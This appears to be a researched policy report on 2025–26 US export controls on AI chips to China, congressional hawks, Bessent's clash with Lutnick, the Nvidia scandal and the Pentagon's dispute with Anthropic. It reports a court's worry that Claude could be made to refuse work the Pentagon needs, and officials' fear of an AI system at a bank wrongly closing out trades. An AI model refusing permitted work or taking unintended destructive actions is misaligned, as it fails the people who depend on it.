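The H200 is a worse bargain, but the same reasoning applies. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives figures for servers with eight chips each. At the 8-bit precision that developers often use for training, a B300 server does 36 quadrillion operations per second and an H200 server does 16, so a Chinese company would need 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server. It would pay more for servers, networking and electricity, but less than 2.25 times as much in total, because each H200 server is cheaper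 and uses less power.

| Cost | B300 system | H200 system of equal power |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $71 | $87 |
| Networking | $19 | $43 |
| Electricity | $10 | $15 |
| Total | $100 | $145 |

The institute also counted the extra layers of switches in a larger network and put the premium at roughly 50%, which Beijing could afford to subsidise.

The institute estimated that if no chips were exported or smuggled, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 sales to China, that lead would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because nobody knew how many chips China would buy or how soon American developers would use a faster 4-bit mode that the H200 lacks.

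These estimates assume unlimited sales. Even under the January rule's cap, Nvidia could supply China with more computing power than Huawei could. An H200 is about 1.32 times as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 910C, so a million H200s would match 1.32 million of Huawei's chips. The forecasts that the institute collected for Huawei's 2026 production are equivalent to between 310,000 and 800,000 Ascend 910Cs.

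### Persuasion, magnets or missing experts?

Trade bargaining best explains the H20 ban and its reversal. The administration imposed the ban on the day it raised tariffs, and lifted it while trying to get rare earths flowing again. Officials may have exaggerated how deliberate this was. Rhodium Group noted that they first called the ban a bargaining chip only when they were giving it up, and Bessent's denial in June suggests that at least one of them hadn't thought of it that way, or didn't want to admit it. Still, China had found that American factories couldn't do without its rare earths, and Trump needed to offer something in return.

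Bargaining explains the H200 approval less well. Trump had already met Xi and left advanced chips out of the discussion. When he approved the H200 five weeks later, Beijing made no visible concession in return and didn't seem to want the chips very much. Within days Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government, *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). Beijing reportedly planned to approve purchases only in exceptional cases, though Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026 (Esposito and Sergi, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, 2026). Trump may have wanted to keep relations friendly in general rather than to get something specific in return.

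Huang's influence is a much more convincing explanation in the case of the H200. Trump changed his mind after speaking to him, against the advice of the secretaries of state and the Treasury. In August, Trump had also called the H20 "obsolete", which two analysts recognised as Nvidia's own description. But he refused Huang the Blackwell chip. Huang seems to have succeeded when he asked for something that Trump could describe as second-best and that brought in money. Trump's habit of bargaining also helped. In his first term he had traded away penalties on ZTE and Huawei when he wanted something from Xi.

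Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University, suspects that private gain was a motive. She draws on other scholars who argue that enriching Trump's circle is a central purpose of his deals abroad. Her main example is the Emirates. Around the time that Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff negotiated access to chips for a company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, an investment firm that Tahnoon also chairs bought $2 billion of digital currency from a business co-founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. The timing is troubling, but it doesn't prove that the purchase was made in exchange for the chips, and she offers no similar evidence about the sales to China.

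She also argues that the administration emptied the expert offices on purpose, because firm rules and the people who defend them get in the way of deals. The loss of staff, which former officials tend to blame for the change in policy, surely mattered for slower work such as the replacement for the diffusion rule. But the H20 ban came less than a week after Feith's dismissal, and the hawks stopped the Blackwell sale in October, after his old directorate had closed. Rubio, Lutnick and Greer were united then. In December Lutnick was sympathetic to Huang, and Trump had cabinet support for the choice he wanted to make. A full technology staff could have given Rubio better figures to argue with, but under Trump it would have had no power to stop the sale.

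## How did the hawks regain influence in 2026?

At the start of 2026, few hawks remained in the White House, and they had just lost a fight over sales of the H200 chip to China. They regained influence first in Congress and then in the cabinet, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became their most forceful ally. By early December, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented American chips, and congressional leaders had agreed to add three sets of export controls to the annual defence bill. Legislators and officials had been preparing most of these measures for months, but they moved quickly only after a scandal at Nvidia and a heavy Republican defeat in the midterm elections.

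### Congress takes up the case

The House set up a select committee on China in January 2023, soon after Republicans won control of the chamber. It could investigate and recommend, but other committees wrote the laws. Under John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who became chairman in 2024, it called for restrictions on companies such as Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Trump then made good relations with Xi Jinping a priority, and the committee had little influence for much of the next two years, as Mint reported in November 2026. It also risked closure under the incoming Democratic majority.

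The hawks got further in the committees that handle export controls. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In the Senate, Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who had lost the fight over the GAIN AI Act, worked with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, concentrated on chipmaking machines. Warren and the Republicans wanted the same restrictions for partly different reasons. Ricketts talks about the threat from communist China. Warren does too, but she talks at least as much about a rich company that she believes bought favours from the government.

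In January 2026, the same week that BIS set the terms for H200 sales, Mast's committee heard from Matt Pottinger and Jon Finer, who both opposed the sales. Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Finer had held the same job under Biden. Their agreement showed how much the two administrations' security officials had in common, but neither man had any say in policy by then.

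A month later, Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, Trump's nominee to lead the National Security Agency, gave Warren a similar warning. He wrote that China was "aggressively" seeking advanced chips to speed up its work on AI-enhanced weapons, according to *NSA pick warns of China pursuing AI chips for weapons* (Chalfant, 2026). Rudd's statement about China's aims doesn't establish how much difference the H200 would make, but it was awkward for an administration that had just approved the chip.

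### Four bills

Congress had a bill to address each of the ways a Chinese company can get advanced computing power: buying American chips under licence, smuggling them, renting them abroad, and using Chinese chips made on foreign machines.

The AI Overwatch Act deals with licensed sales. Mast's original version would have let Congress review and block sales of powerful chips, much as it can with arms sales. Banks and Warren sponsored the measure in the Senate, and it later became an outright ban. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. But Eastland, writing in Business Standard a few days later, described a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation better than the H200. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December.

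If Eastland is right about where the line falls, the ban would mostly put into law a limit that Trump already supported. That would still help the hawks, because he could no longer drop the limit on his own, but it wouldn't reverse his decision on the H200.

To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor the owner's stock. At present an exporter can check who is buying a chip but may not notice if the buyer later moves it to China. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require many foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can report where the chips are. Hindustan Times'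 *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that compulsory tracking would put off foreign customers and could also hurt Microsoft and OpenAI, which want to build data centres overseas.

The Remote Access Security Act covers rented chips. American export law applies to goods, software and technology, but a Chinese developer who uses chips in Malaysia over the internet imports none of them. The bill would give BIS clear authority to control such access as it controls exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). Legislators later also put restrictions on remote access into the AI Overwatch Act. Mast said the White House had added some of that language, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense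 bill*.

Ricketts's MATCH Act covers the machines China needs to make its own chips. American officials would still try to persuade allies to restrict their toolmakers, but if the talks failed within a set period, the officials would impose American controls on the foreign companies. An early version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The negotiators softened this to let the companies service the machines with American permission. Even so, the bill is more contentious abroad than the other three. ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and European leaders urged Washington not to go ahead.

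### From the NSC to the Treasury

After Trump closed the NSC technology directorate, nobody took over its coordinating work. In the summer of 2026 a senior White House official told WIRED that the dispute over Chinese AI was "an argument with ten sides". Cabinet members took their proposals to Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, whose decision usually stood.

Bessent was an unlikely champion for the hawks. His department had opposed Biden's chip controls, and he had called the H20 ban a negotiating chip. But he was in charge of trade relations with China, so he could press for controls and judge how they might affect the talks. By mid-2026 his department had its own reasons to worry about AI. Its officials feared that a malfunctioning system at a large bank could close out trading positions by mistake and crash the economy.

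The Los Angeles Times reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was still also acting national security adviser, and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted tighter chip controls than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took up the related problem of Chinese companies learning from American models. He was a former campaign lawyer with no background in technology, but officials credited him with taking the security problems seriously and letting his staff work on them.

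Bessent and Rubio were in a weaker position than Biden's hawks had been. They had to win each decision separately rather than work from an agreed strategy, and their opponent ran the department that issued the rules.

### Copied models and rented chips

The dispute over copying was about distillation, in which a developer sends an American model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model to respond in the same way. The developer then doesn't have to pay for all the experiments behind the original. Chip controls do little to prevent this, because the American company's own chips produce the answers.

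In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* describes it as a major step towards closing the gap with the best American models. American companies such as Airbnb and Coinbase were already using Chinese models, which are often cheaper and easier to customise. Soon after the release, Bessent called distillation "IP theft" and threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories or add them to the Entity List. Lutnick wrote that his staff had tested Kimi K3 and found it worse than the leading American models. David Sacks, who still advised Trump from outside the government, agreed with Lutnick and wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

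Even if Lutnick is right about the tests, Bessent could still have reason to worry, because a model that trails the best American ones can take their customers if it is good enough and its price is low enough. Sacks's standard was market share, so a popular Chinese model should have alarmed him.

Kimi K3 also affected the argument over chips. A strong Chinese model seemed to support Huang, who had long said that China had enough computing power anyway. The hawks replied that China was getting much of that power from American chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that capacity rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that Moonshot, DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which cannot legally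 be exported to China.

If the hawks were right, the government needed to close loopholes rather than give up on controls. But nobody has shown how much Kimi K3 owed to copying, how much to rented or smuggled chips, and how much to talented Chinese engineers, whom American controls can't restrict. DePue's claim was a social media post, and the institute that produced the estimate favours the controls. Explaining Kimi K3 had become urgent for the hawks, and Bessent and Cairncross chose the explanations that the government could act on.

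They combined denial with support for building open-weight models. Bessent told Wiles that America, Europe and Japan had to develop their own models faster or lose the race, and Lutnick had been discussing incentives for American laboratories to do the same.

### Why Lutnick resisted

The two secretaries' sharpest dispute was over Megaspeed. American officials had suspected since 2024 that the company was diverting Nvidia chips to China, and White House and intelligence officials had urged the Commerce Department to act since the autumn of 2025. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Rubio oversaw a memo on the problem, which Lutnick received in May 2026. Lutnick still didn't put the company on the Entity List. When other agencies raised the matter with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, he said the decision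 was Lutnick's.

Curi and Caputo's sources say that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November and asked why Megaspeed wasn't on the list, and that Lutnick answered, "I don't know. I'll look into it." A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that the conversation took place. But on 13 November Bessent made much the same complaint on television. He said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative had supported listing the company for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Commerce leads the committee of agencies that decides on listings. By November the department had not added any company in more than a year, so it had not carried out Bessent's threat to list Chinese laboratories.

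Lutnick's reported reason was that tougher action could restart the trade war, and he had some evidence for this. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed ones. Less than two weeks later, China announced its broadest controls yet on rare earths, and Washington suspended the BIS rule as part of a truce. Lutnick also saw merit in Huang's argument for keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

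Trump publicly defended Lutnick's motives. He said Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing but had done so to avoid "a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. But the Washington Post reported that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue further restrictions and that Lutnick had objected each time, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. Both accounts could be true if Trump asked for restrictions and then let the matter drop.

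There were other possible motives. Bessent and Lutnick had both wanted to be Treasury secretary and had already clashed over trade. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia shares associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions, but they had not shown that the shares did. Lutnick's fear of a trade war is enough to explain his caution.

### The November rule

On 16 November BIS released the rule on remote access that Bessent had wanted. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The wording made it public that Lutnick had lost and let his department disown the rule.

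The officials who drafted it got around the gap in export law by attaching the condition to the chips, not to the rental. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Using the score for Nvidia's H200:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

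That is far below the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train the largest models. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by dividing a training run among linked sites. The company might still be able to run a finished model at several unconnected sites, each below the limit, because the chips handling one customer's question don't need to exchange data with those handling another's.

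The licence requirement also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys them for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it needs permission for the change. The rule also covers a non-Chinese company that trains a model for a Chinese user, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Exporters have to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't tell them, they must resolve the doubt before shipping.

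Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale got 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Chips used only for commercial recommendation systems are exempt, so a Chinese social media company may keep using them to choose which videos to show people, but the exemption does not cover running a chatbot.

The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees an unusually high risk of diversion. BIS will decide case by case, considering how well each country enforces its own controls, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States don't need these licences if exporters file monthly reports on the shipments.

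In the same document, BIS formally rescinded Biden's diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The new rule revives part of Biden's policy in a narrower form. It controls exports to countries through which chips may leak and favours American-run data centres there, but it sets no national quotas. It leaves Trump's H200 policy unchanged, so officials will still consider sales of such chips to China case by case.

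The rule may face legal trouble. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of its claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable". Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years". China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that week, so Beijing was evidently willing to tolerate more than Lutnick had feared, at least for now.

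### The Nvidia affair

By the time the rule came out, Nvidia was in crisis. On 29 October the New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 8 November he admitted to employees that they had had an affair, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

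He resigned on 12 November, as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value over the following days. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to take him back, and it did 11 days after he left. Bessent had publicly favoured finding someone else.

Nobody has published evidence that Alice Huang was a spy, or that Jensen Huang gave her secrets or favours. Trump said Huang had told him "he had absolutely no idea" that she might be one. China's foreign ministry called the allegation unfounded and a smear. The case against Megaspeed doesn't depend on the affair. The company reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips, and the Justice Department is investigating whether it broke export control laws, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Megaspeed has said there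 is "no evidence" that it illegally sent advanced chips to China. Nvidia says it stopped new shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025.

The affair led reporters and legislators to look more closely at how the Commerce Department had treated Nvidia. The New York Times reported that Kessler had abruptly stopped his department's investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Someone familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened, and the Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure.

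Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, answered legislators' questions in private on 2 December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, Kessler had given him permission to speak to the officials investigating Megaspeed, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that, according to the same summary, early in 2026 the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its planned conditions for H200 sales to China. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, and Teter explained the Chinese companies' position on a call with American agencies. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the changes. It said that agencies have long discussed conditions with companies applying for licences, but Alibaba and ByteDance were the customers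 the conditions were supposed to restrain rather than applicants.

Mast also published licensing records showing that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. But Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close military ties had bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist.

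Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In her opening statement, Warren accused him of lying about smuggling and about the Chinese military's access to his chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also said Nvidia had sold China nearly a million advanced chips. If she meant the H200 licences, she was confusing approvals with sales.

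When Huang told the committee that American companies should get the best chips, Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given those companies priority. Huang said he didn't know the bill's details and didn't recall calling it "detrimental" to the United States, though he had done so in front of reporters a year earlier. Legislators had often relied on his account of what China could do and where his chips went. After that answer, even some of Trump's prominent allies were angry, according to Mint.

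### What changed the votes

In the midterm elections on 3 November, five days after the first report about Alice Huang, Democrats won control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new members don't take their seats until January, so the Congress negotiating the defence bill was the same one that had dropped the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. But its members' interests had changed. Republicans had less reason to fear Trump after such a defeat. Democrats saw a chance to present themselves as the tougher party on national security, and a senior Democratic aide predicted that some who had never been hawks would become hawks. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, promised to work for the chip measures.

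The White House also signalled that it would support some of the new measures. On 23 November, the day Huang's return became known, the Commerce Department finally put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the defence bill. He was the last leader whose consent the sponsors needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the combined text. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the past half century.

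The hawks had done much of this work before the scandal. In January the House voted overwhelmingly for the Remote Access Security Act. On 31 May BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for advanced chips, which had been in doubt since the retreat from the diffusion rule (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). By mid-July legislators were moving to put the three bills into the defence package, and Beijing was protesting (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Bessent had also spent months pressing for the remote access rule.

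The GAIN AI Act had also passed the Senate before negotiators dropped it, which suggests that this might not have been enough. In 2026 three stricter bills survived that stage, while Nvidia's chief executive was defending his own conduct. Saif Khan, the former Biden official, called the affair "an accelerant", which fits the evidence. The scandal and the election came in the same week, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. The sponsors also improved their bills' chances by agreeing to changes, such as a chip ban that Trump could accept and a softer rule on servicing machines.

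The hawks' gains also had limits. Lutnick kept his job, although he was due to face the Banking Committee on 17 December, and Trump planned to host Xi at a summit in Miami that month. If Eastland describes the AI Overwatch Act correctly, the administration could keep licensing H200s for China even after all three bills became law.

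## Are American AI companies the hawks' allies or their targets?

American AI companies have been both allies and targets of the hawks. Most leading developers say the United States must stay ahead of China, and several sell their models to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. But in 2026 the Trump administration used national security powers against Anthropic, the developer whose views on China come closest to the hawks'. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's products in March, and in June the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep its best models from foreigners. Officials with the same views on China were divided over how much control a company should keep over its own models.

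### Allies on China

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours chip controls because he thinks a lead in AI might last. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. They could then offer AI's economic benefits to authoritarian countries that became democratic, and confront the others with superior armed forces, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes. Amodei called this an "entente strategy" and credited it to a draft from RAND. The plan makes sense only if the leading countries remain democracies, so it gave him a reason to worry about American agencies as well as Chinese ones.

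Tarun Chhabra, who had helped plan Biden's chip controls at the NSC, became Anthropic's head of national security policy. In September 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he didn't want American chips to help Chinese companies compete with American ones abroad, which is a commercial aim as well as a security one. He also thought time was short. He said an attacker using Anthropic's models could probably repeat the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax for less than 50 cents. Chhabra praised the Trump administration for getting AI into the armed forces, and said that companies could advise but the government had to set military doctrine.

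Other companies cited China in support of a wider range of requests. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. OpenAI's advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan that March mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. Google asked for similar help with copyright, energy and state regulation. But it complained that Biden's diffusion rule put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies, which made it a less reliable ally in the hawks' effort to deny China AI technology.

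### The race as a sales pitch

Critics say that companies talk up the race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

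Transformer's main funder is the foundation that also funded CSET. In its article, Transformer concedes that some of the people who warn about China believe what they say.

Amodei answered in February 2026 that Anthropic had forgone several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Forgoing revenue is better evidence of sincerity than an advertisement, although keeping chips from Chinese developers also holds back Anthropic's competitors. The critics are more convincing about requests that have little to do with China. An American company might deserve looser copyright rules, but the case for them doesn't depend on what China does. Companies have also used the race with China to argue for opposite policies, with Anthropic favoring restrictions on chip sales and Nvidia opposing them.

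### What the government wants in return

Hawks in government want to see new models before anyone else. If a model can find flaws in software, the first people to have it can repair their own systems before an enemy attacks them. Hawks also want to test whether models could help someone make weapons, and they want companies to guard model weights, because a thief who copies the weights gets a finished model without paying to train it. Above all, they want the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use the best models.

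Biden pursued these aims in an October 2024 national security memorandum, which CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* summarises. Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*.

| Subject | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A civilian office in the Commerce Department tests at least two frontier models before release, if their developers agree | Defence and intelligence agencies write their own test methods and plan a test range |
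| Theft | Intelligence agencies make protecting AI companies a priority | Agencies help willing companies vet staff, secure data centres and stop distillation |
| Military and intelligence use | Agencies reform hiring and contracting to adopt models faster | Agencies get the newest models "without delay", from several suppliers |
| Limits on use | A companion document bans some uses, such as removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons | Agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders answer for its use |
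| Talent | Attracting foreign AI specialists becomes a security priority | Outside experts form a reserve, as the NSCAI had proposed |
| Company control of models in use | No rule | No company may be able to disable or alter a system without approval |

Trump also cancelled the guidance attached to Biden's memorandum, apparently including its list of banned uses. EPIC, the civil liberties group that had sued the NSCAI over its closed meetings, condemned the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), focusing on the limits on what agencies may do. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took Trump's memorandum as a sign of growing caution compared with his hands-off approach of 2025.

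*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz, who had worked on the diffusion rule under Biden, saw more continuity than change. The table mostly supports him. Both presidents wanted faster adoption, better protection against theft and some kind of testing, though Trump gave the security agencies a larger part in testing.

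The rule about company control is the main addition. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The rule clearly forbids a remote "off" switch, but it is less clear whether a company also "prevents use" of a system when it only writes limits into a contract. Trump's officials had been fighting Anthropic over such limits since the previous autumn.

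### The Pentagon bans Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew this when it cleared the company for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

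In autumn 2025, officials negotiating to put Claude on a new Pentagon platform told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on choosing targets without human control and on surveillance of Americans. Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose targets without that control, because a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI could threaten Americans' privacy in ways existing law had not anticipated, so a lawful use might still be dangerous. He had written publicly in January 2026 that democracies needed red lines against their own abuses of AI.

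Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saw this as a company trying to command the armed forces. He told Amodei that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Emil Michael, Hegseth's under secretary for research, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company for permission if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

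On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

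Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts. One law, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier when "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the ban in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. It can only supply a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. She also noted that Michael emailed Amodei about a contract on 4 March, saying "we are very close here", two days after writing a memo in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. She concluded that the administration had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, but agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

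The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product and doesn't mention adversaries, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington used that wording to uphold the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make Claude refuse work the Pentagon needed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the issue was what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

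The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the other law, but the two courts focused on different dangers. Lin was mainly concerned with models that Anthropic had already delivered and could no longer change. The appeals court's reasoning applies better to the next model, because Anthropic would decide how to train it. That danger is real, but it applies to every leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government also conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

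Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but other agencies can use it.

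The Pentagon has enforced the ban unevenly. In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's software by 1 September, but a month later it told them to wait. By August, officials said that almost all the military systems that had used Claude had switched to other models. These systems included Project Maven, which now suggests targets for air strikes. Google chose to stop working with the Pentagon in 2018 after its staff rebelled against Maven, but the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, which wanted to keep working for the military, rather than accept the company's two conditions.

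### Mythos and the order of 2 June

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company first offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Officials had known about it since February and feared for power grids, banks and government networks. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared AI's powers to "digital nuclear weapons".

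The Pentagon had just banned Anthropic, the maker of Mythos, which might be the best new cyberweapon in the world. "Panic set in," a former official told the New York Times. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, got permission to use Mythos experimentally and looked for weaknesses in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the danger to banks with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who helped reopen talks with Anthropic. Amodei met senior officials at the White House on 17 April.

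The administration then argued about whether to inspect new models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested an approval process like the one for medicines, but Wiles and David Sacks quickly played this down. Sacks said the real problem was that Chinese models would have similar hacking skills within about six months, so America should use that time to strengthen its defences. That is a sensible reason to hurry, but inspecting American models could still help by showing officials what they will soon have to defend against. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* also describes a struggle over whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should run the tests.

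Bessent and Wiles backed the executive order on voluntary reviews, but Sacks persuaded Trump to shelve it on 21 May. Hegseth had thought the order too weak, a White House official told Politico, while Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had tried to satisfy both the industry and the security agencies.

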